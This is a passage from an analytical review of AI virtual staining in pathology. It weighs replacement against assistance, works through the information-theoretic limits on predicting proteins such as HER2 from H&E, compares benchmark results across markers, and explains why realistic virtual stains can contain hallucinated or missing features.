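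The environmental case for virtual staining is weaker with H&E than with IHC. Thiel (2022), in *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Gastrointestinal Biopsies*, reports that handling one jar of gut biopsies emitted the equivalent of 0.29 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about as much as driving 0.7 miles. The largest share, 36%, came from the machine that prepares tissue for embedding in wax, and a virtual stain made from an ordinary cut section still needs that step. By contrast, Geldenhuys, Schollenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Anatomical Pathology*, describe a study of a laboratory in Lille, France, where purchased supplies caused the most emissions, particularly chemicals and above all the antibodies used for IHC.

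Saving water is a weak argument for virtual staining. Bai and colleagues say that chemical staining uses more than a million litres a year worldwide, but a million litres is only 1,000 cubic metres, less than half an Olympic swimming pool. Either the true figure is far higher or the saving is negligible. Klein reports that Pictor Labs overlooked water at first and made it a main focus only after business partners kept bringing it up.

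### How much chemical staining varies

Advocates of replacement also point out that the chemical stain is an inconsistent reference, and there is good evidence for this. *Quantification of histochemical stains using whole slide imaging* (2015) reported the ratio between hematoxylin and eosin on sections of appendix. The ratio ranged from 0.57 to 0.89 across six regional laboratories, with the highest more than 50% above the lowest, and from 0.69 to 0.93 across three staining machines. The measuring method itself varied by about 7% between scanners or over time, much too little to explain the gap between laboratories.

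IHC can fail. *Proficiency testing in immunohistochemistry* (Vyberg and Nielsen, 2015) summarises results from NordiQC, which checks staining quality at about 700 laboratories in 80 countries. Between 2003 and 2015, its assessors examined more than 30,000 slides and judged about 20% of the breast cancer stains and about 30% of the general ones insufficient for diagnosis. Common causes were badly diluted antibodies and mistakes in uncovering the binding site. These figures are more than a decade old, and better laboratory practice could fix many of the faults without virtual staining.

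A trained network gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so it removes variation from reagents and technicians. It can also do better than chemical staining on damaged tissue. In the autopsy study, about 26% of the test areas had poor chemical staining, mainly because the tissue had begun to break down before preservation, and the virtual H&E showed clearer nuclei there. But the group had no good chemical stain of these areas for comparison and left them out of its measurements, so the claim that the virtual stain was right in them rests on visual inspection and on the argument that immune cells keep their shape longer than other cells.

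Consistent stains also aren't necessarily accurate. A network learns from chemical stains, and if a fifth of them are inadequate, it learns from those too unless the developers remove them. The UCLA group removed them, first with software and then by checking the remaining pairs by eye. Variation in the input images can also make virtual stains less consistent. De Haan and colleagues used eight extra networks to recolour their training images so that their model could handle H&E slides of different shades, but they say it would need more data to handle other makes of scanner or very different H&E.

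Variation in H&E staining may matter less to pathologists than its measured size implies. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* notes that human vision compensates well for differences in staining, and that these differences matter more with digital imaging. *Reliable computational quantification of liver fibrosis is compromised by inherent staining variation* supports this for liver scarring. Human scores tracked a stain-free measurement of collagen more closely than computer measurements of stained slides did, and the study recommends considering stain-free methods. Developers cite staining variation as a reason to replace the slides that pathologists read, but it matters more when software reads the slides.

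The standard of "no worse" also depends on which chemical slides the virtual stain is compared with. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* noted in 2026 that laboratories still have no universally accepted objective standard for an adequate H&E stain. A virtual stain could therefore match the chemical slides of a weak laboratory and fall short of those of a good one.

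### Assistance

Kenneth To runs ViewsML, a virtual-staining company that computes IHC from H&E. In *Virtual Staining and the Next Era of Pathology* (2026), he describes virtual staining as a digital layer that "sits above existing workflows" and calls chemical IHC a gold standard that provides direct evidence of a protein. He wants laboratories to stop ordering chemical IHC by default and use it for "targeted, confirmatory" tests.

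On this view, the pathologist keeps the real H&E slide and never depends on the virtual image alone. If a chemical test confirms any finding that decides the treatment, a wrong virtual stain can waste the pathologist's attention or prompt an unnecessary test, but it can't settle the diagnosis by itself. De Haan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on biopsies from 58 kidney patients and found that adding virtual special stains to H&E improved the preliminary diagnoses overall, although it made some worse.

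To also argues that a virtual stain is easier to check than other software that predicts proteins from H&E. Much of that software returns one score for the whole slide, such as the probability that a tumour carries a certain marker. A virtual stain shows which cells are predicted to carry it, so a pathologist can notice, for example, that scar tissue is coloured where the protein shouldn't be. This is a real advantage, but only for errors that look odd. If the network colours the right kind of cell but the protein is absent, a pathologist can't detect the mistake from either the virtual image or the H&E slide.

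The weak point is that some patients with a negative virtual stain would never have the chemical test, since virtual stains are expected to reduce the number of cases that need physical testing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 breast tumours carry a marker, the virtual stain finds 95% of them, and the laboratory runs the real antibody only on tumours that look positive. The virtual stain would then replace the chemical one for ten patients who have the marker, and they could miss a drug that might help them. The laboratory could avoid this by testing everyone, but then it would save no tissue or reagents. De Haan and colleagues also expect that virtual stains may eventually allow laboratories to leave out some real special stains, so virtual stains can gradually go from assisting chemical stains to replacing them without anyone deciding on it.

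### Software and research only

Few people defend this position as a rule, but several come close to it. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, warn doctors against reading translated images, but say they don't want to discourage using the same methods to produce extra training data for software. According to *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis*, virtual stains can also reduce the colour differences between hospitals' slides that cause errors in software, and can improve predictions of patients' survival.

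One view is that virtual stains are acceptable for developing software and for research, but not for diagnosing individual patients. On this view, an error in one image matters far less when a conclusion rests on thousands of them. A developer can also test the finished software on real slides, and a researcher studying an archive wants only an average. A doctor treating one patient has only that patient's image, so averaging cannot correct an error in it.

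This works only if the errors are random. Suppose a virtual stain misjudges the amount of collagen by about 20% per slide, too high as often as too low. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of slides, so over 400 slides it would be about 1%. If the network instead overestimates collagen by 20% on every slide, the average of 400 slides is still 20% too high. A comparison between two groups of patients could still be valid if the network overestimated equally in both. But most researchers want to compare diseased tissue with healthy tissue, and that comparison would fail if the network made larger errors in diseased tissue.

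Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect systematic errors. When a network is trained to make its output resemble a collection of real images, the mix of cases in that collection affects its output. If one tumour in five in the collection carried a marker, training would push an unpaired network to show the marker in about one new tumour in five, whatever the true rate. The network would then give the wrong rate for an archive from a hospital with a different mix of patients, and adding more slides would not help.

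Using virtual stains in research can also affect patients, because people may later take a drug that was first tested in animals. Charles River Laboratories, which does such testing, piloted Pictor Labs' virtual stains on rat brains. Crouch, one of its veterinary pathologists, sees advantages such as shorter waits, less chemical use and several stains on a single section. But Klein reports that Dan Rudmann, who leads the company's digital work on animal studies, is mainly concerned about missing or misreading a finding. *Autofluorescence Virtual Staining System for H&E Histology and Multiplex Immunofluorescence*, a study of lung cancer, calls for more validation before virtual stains replace real ones in research or in the clinic.

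### No interpretation without verification

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2018 about translating one type of medical image into another, mostly brain scans, and named automatic H&E staining among the uses that worried them. They concluded that translated images "should not be used for direct interpretation (e.g. by doctors)" without proper tools to verify the translation.

Their reason is again the mix of cases in the target collection. If it contains too many or too few examples of a disease, the network can add or remove signs of that disease while still producing a convincing picture, as theirs did with brain tumours. Nobody can list in advance every feature a doctor might need, so nobody can confirm that the network has preserved them all. A doctor reading the image cannot tell which parts came from the patient.

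Rivenson and colleagues accept that adversarial training is prone to hallucination, and they propose paired training with a pixel loss to address this. De Haan and colleagues support this approach with a kidney example in which CycleGAN confused the membranes around the tubules with the brush-like inner surface of the tubule cells, while their paired method did not.

Paired training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Cohen and colleagues included paired training in their warning, and found that even a model trained with only a pixel loss failed on tumours when its training images contained none. The pixel loss can also be a small part of the training signal. In de Haan's networks, it made up about 1% of the total loss and the adversarial loss about 99%, although a term's share of the loss is only a rough guide to its influence.

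Ozcan has since moved towards the same demand. In *Optical digital twins for disease prevention, diagnosis, therapy, and intervention*, published in August 2026, he and his co-authors still argue that computation can replace slow and costly laboratory work. But they also warn that expert pathologists may fail to spot a realistic hallucination, and call for automatic checks that compare each virtual stain with the raw optical measurements. His group has built a checking program called AQuA, which he describes in UCLA's *Autonomous detection of AI hallucinations in digital pathology* as "a layer of trust". Cohen and colleagues never specified what a proper tool would have to do, so it is unclear whether such a program would satisfy them.

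### Where the views agree and what divides them

The table compares what each view would allow.

| Use | Replacement | Assistance | Software and research only | Verification first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training software to outline nuclei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring a protein across an archive of slides | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Reading virtual special stains beside H&E until the real ones arrive | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a check |
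| Skipping an antibody test because the virtual stain is negative | After a trial | Disputed | No | Only with a check |
| Diagnosing from virtual stains alone | After a trial | No | No | Only with a check |

Several of these positions can hold at once. Rothney recommends that a laboratory first run virtual stains alongside chemical ones and then switch selected types of case to virtual stains, so assistance becomes a step towards replacement. Replacement is also compatible with verification, since a laboratory could require both a trial before the switch and a check on each virtual slide. A trial can show that virtual stains lead to the wrong diagnosis in, say, 2% of cases, but a pathologist can't tell from the trial whether the case on the screen is one of them.

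The sharpest conflict is between people who would let a doctor use a virtual stain for an individual patient and people who would not. Most of it comes down to questions of fact:

- Does the input image contain the information that the chemical stain would reveal? Replacement and assistance both assume that it does. If two tumours look identical in the input but differ in HER2, no trial or better training method will let a network tell them apart.
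- How often do networks make believable errors, and are those errors random? Archive research can tolerate many random errors but few systematic ones.
- Can software catch a believable error without a real stain to compare? If it can, the main objection to letting doctors read virtual stains loses much of its force.
- Are virtual stains wrong more often than chemical stains are inadequate? The answer may differ between H&E, which pathologists read well despite its variation, and IHC, which fails more often.
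- Do pathologists still order the real test after seeing a convincing virtual one? Assistance is safer than replacement only if they do.

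## Whether the source image holds what the stain would show

A laboratory that skips an antibody test because the virtual stain looks negative assumes that the source image contained enough information to predict the test's result. If it didn't, no network can make up for the gap, because processing an image cannot add information about the tissue it shows. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

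### The limit on any computation

Let S be the fact a doctor wants to know about a specimen, such as whether a tumour carries HER2. Let X be the source image and V the virtual stain that a network computes from X. The network has no access to the specimen itself, so V can depend on S only through X:

S → X → V

For any chain of this kind, the data processing inequality holds:

I(S; V) ≤ I(S; X)

The mutual information I(S; X) is the average amount by which X reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero if the image looks the same whether or not the tumour carries HER2. No computation on an image can yield more information about the specimen than the image contains. The random noise that a diffusion model starts from adds no information about the specimen, because it has no connection to the patient.

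*On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications* (Sengupta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to virtual stains. An ideal observer, which uses every relevant detail of the source image as well as possible, could never do better with a virtual stain than with the source image.

Suppose 100 tumours look identical in H&E and 30 of them carry a marker. A network that colours all 100 as negative is wrong about 30, and no network working from H&E alone can expect to do better. A network that gives each tumour a 30% chance of being coloured positive is wrong about 42 on average, because it misses 21 of the 30 carriers and falsely stains 21 of the other 70. But its images contain the right proportion of positive tumours, so as a collection they look more like real ones, which is what adversarial training rewards.

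What a virtual stain can show depends on the input image. Unstained tissue under ultraviolet light gives off signals that an H&E slide lacks, so the limits of H&E input don't apply to label-free HER2 staining. In *Label-Free Virtual HER2 Immunohistochemical Staining of Breast Tissue using Deep Learning*, three pathologists graded HER2 as accurately from the virtual stain as from the chemical one.

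### What training adds

A trained network also uses what it learned from other patients. If tumours with a certain look usually carried the marker in the training images, the network can colour the next such tumour brown. It has in effect estimated P(S | X), the probability of the fact given the image. A pathologist who has never compared thousands of H&E tiles with their HER2 stains lacks this estimate, so a virtual stain can inform that pathologist even though it adds no information to X. The same applies to software. In experiments by Sengupta and colleagues, virtual stains helped small networks, but large ones did as well or better with the original images.

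*Histopathology-based protein multiplex generation using deep learning* presents HistoPlexer, a model that converts H&E images of metastatic melanoma into maps of several proteins. In a separate group of patients, adding features from these maps improved predictions of survival and immune subtype over H&E features alone. All the information the maps held about those patients came from their H&E slides, but the maps presented it in a form that the prediction software could use.

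A network can also score well by learning how common a result is among other patients, without reading the slide in front of it. About 20–25% of breast cancers are HER2-positive, according to *Deep generative virtual staining for breast cancer*. A network that ignored its input and always produced a pale, negative image would therefore be right about 75–80% of the time, but wrong about every patient who needs a HER2-targeted drug. An accuracy figure for virtual HER2 staining is hard to interpret without the share of positive cases in the test.

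### From structure to protein

Generating an H&E image from unstained tissue is the easiest of the common tasks. H&E mostly shows structure, such as nuclei, cell borders and fibres, and optical signals from unstained tissue show much of it too. Once the network has identified a nucleus, it can colour it correctly.

Turning H&E into a collagen stain is somewhat harder. Eosin colours collagen, muscle and cell bodies pink, whereas Masson's trichrome makes collagen blue and muscle red. The collagen is already in the H&E image, but the network has to distinguish it from other pink material by its texture and arrangement. Fine, scattered fibres provide less of this information than a thick scar does.

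*Roadmap on Deep Learning for Microscopy* (2023) described both label-free staining and stain-to-stain translation as proven equal in quality to chemical stains. That may be defensible for H&E and some special stains, but it doesn't follow for IHC, because no colour in an H&E image corresponds to one protein. The network has to infer the protein from its effects on the cell, or from the type of cell that usually carries it.

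How well a model can predict a protein marker from H&E depends on the protein. Balezo, Trullo and colleagues (2025) trained a model called MIPHEI to make these predictions and tested it on colorectal cancer.

| Marker | Cells that carry it | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Pan-cytokeratin | Epithelial cells, including most tumour cells | 0.93 |
| Alpha-SMA | Smooth muscle and some scar-forming cells | 0.83 |
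| CD3e | T cells | 0.68 |
| CD20 | B cells | 0.36 |
| CD68 | Macrophages | 0.28 |

A pathologist can usually recognise epithelium and muscle in H&E without any antibody, so the markers at the top of the table add little to what the slide already shows. T cells and B cells are both small and round with dark nuclei, and separating them is a common reason for ordering IHC. Part of the drop in F1 score may come from rarity, since a few false positives lower the score more when few cells carry the marker.

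In 2018, Lahiani and colleagues trained a model to translate images of slides stained for two proteins, Ki67 and CD8, into images showing FAP, a protein on activated connective-tissue cells. They noted that the model could not learn the translation if FAP caused no visible change in the input image. The model located FAP fairly well, so they concluded that FAP must leave some visible trace.

### HER2 and its lowest scores

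HER2 is a receptor on the cell membrane that promotes growth. Strongly positive tumours usually have many extra copies of the HER2 gene and tend to grow aggressively. This growth can show in H&E as large, irregular nuclei and many dividing cells, but aggressive tumours without HER2 can look the same.

Pathologists score the chemical stain as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, according to how strongly and completely it outlines the tumour cells. A score of 3+ is positive. A score of 2+ is uncertain, so the laboratory counts copies of the gene with a separate test, in situ hybridisation. For years, scores of 0 and 1+ both meant negative. *H&E to IHC virtual staining methods in breast cancer* (Klöckner, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 guideline update under which pathologists may report tumours scored 1+ or 2+ as "HER2-low". Patients with such tumours can be eligible for drugs that target HER2.

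The line between 0 and 1+ can therefore now affect treatment. A tumour scores 1+ if more than a tenth of its cells have a faint, broken outline. There is no obvious reason why such a small difference in one surface protein would change the shape of a cell or the arrangement of a gland. *Feature Learning with Multi-Stage Vision Transformers on Inter-Modality HER2 Status Scoring* (2025) calls accurate prediction of HER2-low tumours an open challenge, but it uses "HER2-low" for scores of 0 and 1+, which the guideline puts in different categories. A model can do well on that grouping without distinguishing patients who may receive the drug from those who may not.

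### The argument that the task is ill-posed

*PAINT* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes virtual IHC as "fundamentally ill-posed", meaning that the available data don't determine a single answer. H&E shows the form of the tissue, which proteins affect only indirectly. Two regions that look alike can differ in their proteins because of the mix of cells, their surroundings or the stage of the disease. A network trained to give one correct output per input may then stain such regions wrongly, for example by colouring cells outside the tumour.

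Klöckner and colleagues raise the same doubt about HER2. Pathologists can't tell from an H&E image whether a cell carries HER2, so virtual staining must rely on patterns that people don't notice. Klöckner and colleagues say such patterns may not exist for every marker.

Ma, Lu and colleagues respond with a model, also called PAINT, that builds the image in a different order. It first computes from the H&E image a coarse grid that shows roughly where staining belongs. A second network then fills in finer and finer grids, each guided by the coarser ones. This should help keep the stain in the right part of the tissue. But the model still cannot distinguish two tumours whose H&E images are identical and whose real stains differ, because both start from the same coarse grid.

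The empirical reply to the ill-posedness argument is that tissue form may predict some proteins well enough to be useful. The results for PAINT support that reply up to a point. Ma, Lu and colleagues used IHC4BC, a public collection of breast cancer tiles with between 52 and 60 patients per marker, and trained and tested on different patients. UNI-2, a pretrained pathology network, extracted features from the H&E image, the virtual stain or the real stain, and a predictor estimated the clinical score from those features. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a predictor no better than always giving the average.

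| Marker and score | From H&E | From PAINT's virtual stain | From the real stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor (ER), amount of staining | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Progesterone receptor (PR), amount of staining | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Ki67, share of nuclei stained | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

PAINT's virtual stains gave better predictions than the H&E images they came from. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the predictor was not an ideal observer and PAINT had learned from thousands of real IHC tiles. But the virtual stains from all seven other methods gave worse predictions than plain H&E on Ki67, and those from six of the seven did on ER. Even PAINT fell far short of the real stain on PR, where it explained about half of the variation between tiles.

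For HER2, accuracy rose from 80% with H&E to 98% with PAINT's virtual stains. But the test excluded every case scored 2+ and counted 0 and 1+ together as negative. It therefore covered only the widest contrast on the scale, between strong staining and little or none, and did not measure whether the stains could identify HER2-low cases. The HER2 collection had 52 patients before the 2+ cases were removed, so each of the four test groups held about a dozen people at most, regardless of how many tiles they supplied.

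On BCI, a public collection of H&E and HER2 tiles, the average amount of brown in *UNIStainNet*'s images rose in the correct order from 0 to 3+. This is some evidence that H&E contains a graded signal, but individual tumours can still overlap, so the averages don't show how many 1+ tumours would be mistaken for 0. *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* (2026) proposes its virtual IHC as a possible low-cost substitute for protein tests. Its results include an FID of 124 on ER images, against 257 for CycleGAN (lower is better). But FID compares sets of images, so a model can score well while giving patients each other's results.

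### The breast cancer benchmark

Klöckner and colleagues reviewed 28 methods for computing breast cancer IHC from H&E. Several of the original papers had tested all four HER2 scores, with much weaker results than PAINT's 98%. When two pathologists assessed images from pyramid pix2pix, a 2022 method, fewer than 40% matched the real stain's HER2 level. A classifier reached 60% accuracy on images from another method, DeReStainer, and a diffusion model called PST-DIFF reached 72% when software sorted its images into four categories. These figures come from different data and scoring methods, so they can't be used to rank the staining methods, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the middle HER2 scores.

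Another model, DeepSIT, reproduced HER2 scores of 0 and 1+ best and 3+ worst, and Klöckner and colleagues say this matches earlier studies. A network that produces pale images whenever the H&E is ambiguous would show the same pattern, so good results on negative tumours may be only weak evidence that H&E images contain information about HER2.

Klöckner and colleagues then trained three published models on MIST, a public collection of tile pairs from neighbouring breast sections. Their most relevant measure compares how much brown of each intensity appears in the virtual and real tiles. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and it does not account for where in the tile the brown lies.

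| Marker and test set | Pyramid pix2pix | ASP | PSPStain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, MIST | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| PR, MIST | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Ki67, MIST | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| HER2, MIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HER2, BCI | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

No model came close to the real amount of stain for any marker. PSPStain, which is penalized in training for producing the wrong amount of brown stain, did best on three of the four markers in MIST. It did worst on HER2 tiles from BCI, which were not in its training data. So at least part of what it learned was specific to the MIST slides rather than a general link between tissue form and HER2.

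The benchmark can't show which markers H&E contains information about, because scores differ more between models than between markers, and a poor score can come from a poor model. Klöckner and colleagues judged pyramid pix2pix's images to be highly blurred, and found that ASP's images kept the tissue's form but lacked the defining features of an IHC slide.

The training data cause a further problem. *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* (2025) points out that using pairs from neighbouring sections assumes both that tissue form in H&E predicts the protein and that two sections containing different cells share the same diagnostic information. A bad result could mean that either assumption is false. HER2match, a newer collection, has H&E and HER2 images of the same section, so tests on it depend much less on the second assumption.

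### VirtualMultiplexer

Pati, Karkampouna and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating histopathology workflows with generative AI-based virtually multiplexed tumour profiling*, tested six markers in prostate cancer. Their VirtualMultiplexer extends the contrastive method CUT and trains one model per marker on unpaired images from 210 patients. CUT does not constrain the colour, so experts marked stained and unstained cells on the real IHC images, and an extra network trained on those marks checked the virtual cells.

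A pathologist judged 50 real and 50 virtual images per marker, knowing which were which. On average, 71% of the virtual images and 78% of the real ones had acceptable staining, but the results varied widely by marker. For NKX3.1, a protein in the nuclei of prostate gland cells, and CD146, which marks blood vessels among other things, 96% of the virtual images were acceptable, a higher share than for the real stains. For the androgen receptor, which many prostate cancer drugs act against, 46% of the virtual images were acceptable. The pathologist rejected 42%, mostly because staining was uneven or missing from cells that should have been stained.

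These differences fit the idea that a network does best when a protein follows a structure visible in H&E. Pati and colleagues show an error that also fits this idea. The model got NKX3.1 wrong in gland cells that had invaded the surrounding tissue, which still carried the protein but were no longer in their usual place.

The training images were unpaired, and the pathologist judged whether the pattern, location and strength of staining were plausible, so an "acceptable" image could still be wrong for the patient. For example, an image showing normal NKX3.1 in a tumour's glands could have passed even if the tumour had lost NKX3.1.

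### GigaTIME

Microsoft's *GigaTIME*, published in *Cell* in December 2025, describes the largest attempt so far to predict proteins from H&E. The model learned from 40 million cells imaged with both H&E and multiplex immunofluorescence, which marks many proteins in one section with fluorescent labels. It outputs maps of 21 channels, mostly proteins involved in the immune response to tumours. Microsoft and its partners ran it on slides from 14,256 cancer patients and found 1,234 statistically significant links between the predicted proteins and features such as mutations, cancer stage and survival.

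They then ran the same model on 10,200 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. The average predicted protein levels per cancer subtype had a correlation of 0.88 between the two groups. But both sets of predictions came from the same network, so the correlation shows only that H&E slides of a given cancer lead to similar predictions in both collections. If the network mistook one kind of immune cell for another, it would do so in both, and the correlation would stay high.

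The 1,234 links have a similar weakness. Each virtual protein is computed from the H&E slide alone, so a link between virtual CD138 and a mutation is really a link between the mutation and something in the H&E image. How well that something represents CD138 depends on the model's accuracy for that protein. Microsoft labels the channels as high, medium or low confidence according to their accuracy on test slides, so researchers can at least decide which links to check first with real antibodies.

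Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026), in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, replaced part of the model with a network pretrained on a large collection of pathology slides. To measure accuracy, they divided each map into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about the size of a cell, and correlated the virtual and real staining across the squares. Accuracy improved for nuclei, epithelium, markers of cell division and cell death, and several markers of myeloid cells, the family that includes macrophages. It did not clearly improve for some markers of vessels, connective tissue and sparse immune cells, including CD20, which MIPHEI also predicted poorly. The main test set had 9,204 tiles from only five patients with lung cancer. Four other sets, covering brain, breast, colon and another type of lung cancer, had about 10 to 20 patients each.

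### An image or a score

Software can also skip the synthetic image and predict the result directly. HistoTME, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Spatial Immunometabolic Analysis of the Tumor Microenvironment*, uses H&E slides of lung cancer to predict 30 scores for the activity of immune and connective-tissue genes. On average, its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with RNA measurements from the tumours. Doctors and researchers can use that figure to judge roughly how far to trust the scores.

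A virtual stain does not include the probability that its colouring is correct. A membrane that the network coloured brown at 55% probability looks as definite as one it coloured at 99%. Microsoft's confidence labels apply to a whole protein channel, not to a particular slide or cell.

The rules for reading stains can also magnify small errors. Klöckner and colleagues explain that a breast cancer generally counts as ER-positive if at least 1% of its tumour cells stain, and that patients with ER-negative tumours don't benefit from hormone therapy. A virtual stain that wrongly coloured 2% of the negative nuclei in each tumour would therefore make every ER-negative tumour count as positive. The developer of a direct predictor can instead choose the cut-off using cases whose ER status is known and report, for example, that 4 of every 100 tumours called negative were really positive.

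Kenneth To argues that the advantage of an image is that it shows location. It can show, for example, whether immune cells have entered a tumour or gathered at its edge. Microsoft presents GigaTIME as an advance on models that report only an average for the whole tissue. PAINT's results suggest that a virtual stain may also be a useful intermediate step for software. However, the comparison between PAINT and H&E features was uneven, because PAINT had trained on real IHC tiles while the H&E features came from a general-purpose network. A fairer test would train a direct predictor on the same tiles.

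For HER2 in breast cancer, the choice of drug depends mainly on one category for the whole tumour. A predicted category with a measured error rate would therefore give the doctor nearly all the information a virtual slide could, and would also show how often the prediction is wrong, which the slide does not. For mapping immune cells, a virtual image can offer much more than a score, but only if it puts the proteins on the right cells. Usuyama and colleagues say their results do not establish that it does.

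## Why a realistic image can be wrong

A virtual stain that shows a protein on the wrong cells can look as good as a correct one. Chemical stains fail too, but usually in visible ways, such as weak colour, a folded section or a bubble covering part of it. A network trained to make its output resemble good slides can make mistakes without any of these signs.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a feature in a virtual stain that the specimen lacks, or the absence of a feature that it has. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) measures hallucination by how much each virtual tile differs from the real stain of the same tissue. This is practical, but it assumes that the real stain is right. The paper includes a real H&E tile with a blemish that the virtual tile correctly leaves out, yet this difference worsens the virtual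 tile's score.

In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish recognizable errors from those that look like real tissue. The table uses their division and most of their examples.

| Error in the virtual stain | Does it look wrong? | What it could do to a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, odd colours, apparent folds | Usually | The pathologist rejects the image and needs a chemical stain |
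| Invented tumour cells in benign tissue | No | A patient without cancer receives a cancer diagnosis |
| Invented mitoses (dividing cells) in a tumour | No | The tumour gets too high a grade |
| Invented lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, around a tumour | No | The doctor misjudges how well a treatment will work |
| Missing lymphocytes in a transplanted lung | No | The doctor misses that the body is rejecting the organ |

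The last row comes from a real patient. The chemical H&E slide showed many immune cells in the lung, which suggested acute rejection. Huang and colleagues also used two poorly trained networks to make virtual H&E images of the same tissue. One produced strange colours and blurred nuclei, so its images were useless but harmless. The other produced images that looked well stained but lacked many of the lymphocyte nuclei, and a pathologist could have concluded from them that there was no rejection. Images from a properly trained network matched the chemical slide. This is one case with deliberately poor networks, so it shows that such an error is possible, but not how often a finished product would make it.

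### The price of looking authentic

Some realistic errors come from missing information. As with the 100 identical-looking tumours, suppose that spots of tissue on a slide look the same but 30% of them are really positive. A network that leaves them all unstained is wrong on 30% of them, while one that colours a random 30% brown is wrong on 42% on average (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

The second network's images look more realistic because they contain as much brown as real ones. An adversarial loss rewards this even if the discriminator receives the input, because real stains of this tissue are also positive 30% of the time.

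A network trained only on squared pixel error would colour every spot the same pale brown, at 30% of full strength, because that gives the lowest average error.

| Output on the identical tissue | Spots wrong | Average squared error | Resembles a set of real stains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brown anywhere | 30% | 0.30 | No |
| Pale brown everywhere | None fully right | 0.21 | No |
| Full brown on a random 30% | 42% | 0.42 | Yes |

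None of the three is safe. The first misses every positive spot, although a laboratory would soon notice that its virtual stains never contained any brown. With the second, a pathologist could score the faint brown on a HER2 slide as 1+, even though faint brown looks like a cautious compromise.

The problem is worse for rare features. If a share p of the spots is positive, the always-negative network is wrong in p of the spots and the authentic-looking network is wrong in 2p(1 − p), almost twice as many when p is small. If one cell in 100 were dividing and the source image gave no clue which, 99 of every 100 dividing cells in the authentic-looking images would be in the wrong place.

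The doubling is not a quirk of the example. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a similar result for restoring damaged or incomplete images. (This is a different Cohen from the one who warned doctors against translated scans in 2018.) Their bound is:

U(P) ≥ η(P) · N

N is the uncertainty about the true image that remains once the input is known. P measures how far the outputs for a given input differ from the true images that could have produced it, so P = 0 means perfect realism. U(P) is the smallest uncertainty in the error that any method can reach at that level of realism. The factor η(P) is 2 at P = 0 and falls towards 1 as the outputs become less realistic. With perfect realism, the uncertainty in the error is therefore at least 2N, whichever network is used.

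Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues tested the theory by enlarging images and filling in missing parts, not by staining tissue. What it implies for virtual staining depends on N. When the input fully determines the correct output, N and 2N are both zero, so a realistic image need not be less accurate. Computing H&E from unstained tissue comes close to this case, while computing HER2 from H&E is much further from it.

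### Tumours added and removed

Even when the input shows a feature clearly, a network can alter it, as Cohen and colleagues showed in 2018. They trained networks to translate one type of brain MRI scan, Flair, into another, T1, using a public set of synthetic images. Tumours are visible in Flair images, and the set included matching T1 images, so they could check every result.

They started with 1,700 image slices, half of them with a tumour, and kept 300 for testing. Then they varied the share of tumour images among the T1 training examples in 11 steps from 0% to 100%. At each step they trained three networks, 33 in all:

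- a CycleGAN, trained on unpaired images, with the Flair examples always half healthy and half tumour;
- a paired network with an adversarial loss, whose discriminator saw the input;
- a paired network with only a pixel loss.

A separate classifier, used in place of a doctor, determined whether each translated test image contained a tumour. If the translations had been faithful, its answers would have stayed the same regardless of the training mix.

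CycleGAN's results changed most. As the share of T1 examples with tumours rose, the classifier found tumours in more of the translated images, including those of healthy brains. The network removed tumours from images of sick brains when none of the examples contained one, and added them to images of healthy brains when all of the examples did. Some of the added tumours were hard to spot.

The classifier's results varied less for the paired adversarial network. But that network's pixel error changed with the share of tumour images in its training data, and in the sample images the tumours grew as that share rose. The pixel-only network was the most consistent and failed badly only when its training data contained no tumours. It could translate healthy brains after training on tumour images alone, probably because every tumour image also contains healthy tissue.

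The classifier was right on only 80% of the test images, so its individual results are unreliable, but its errors don't easily explain the trend across the 11 steps. The researchers say the extreme mixes are exaggerated, since nobody would knowingly train a clinical network on healthy examples alone. A hospital could still come close by accident if a rare disease is missing from the training slides.

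### The same errors in tissue

*Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* describes networks trained to compute HER2 images from H&E images, using 17 slides that a laboratory had washed and restained. Washing had torn away some connective tissue, so the HER2 images sometimes lacked tissue that the H&E images showed. The resulting network occasionally removed connective tissue that was present in both real images, because it had learned to reproduce the gaps in the damaged examples.

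More often the shapes are right and the colour is wrong. *Ensuring accurate stain reproduction in deep generative networks for virtual immunohistochemistry* (2022) reports that a standard CycleGAN reproduced the form of the cells very accurately but tended to stain the wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to generate a virtual stain for PHH3, a protein that marks dividing cells, from H&E slides of breast tissue. The virtual stains agreed well with the real ones but contained sporadic brown artefacts. A nucleus wrongly coloured brown could be mistaken for a dividing cell.

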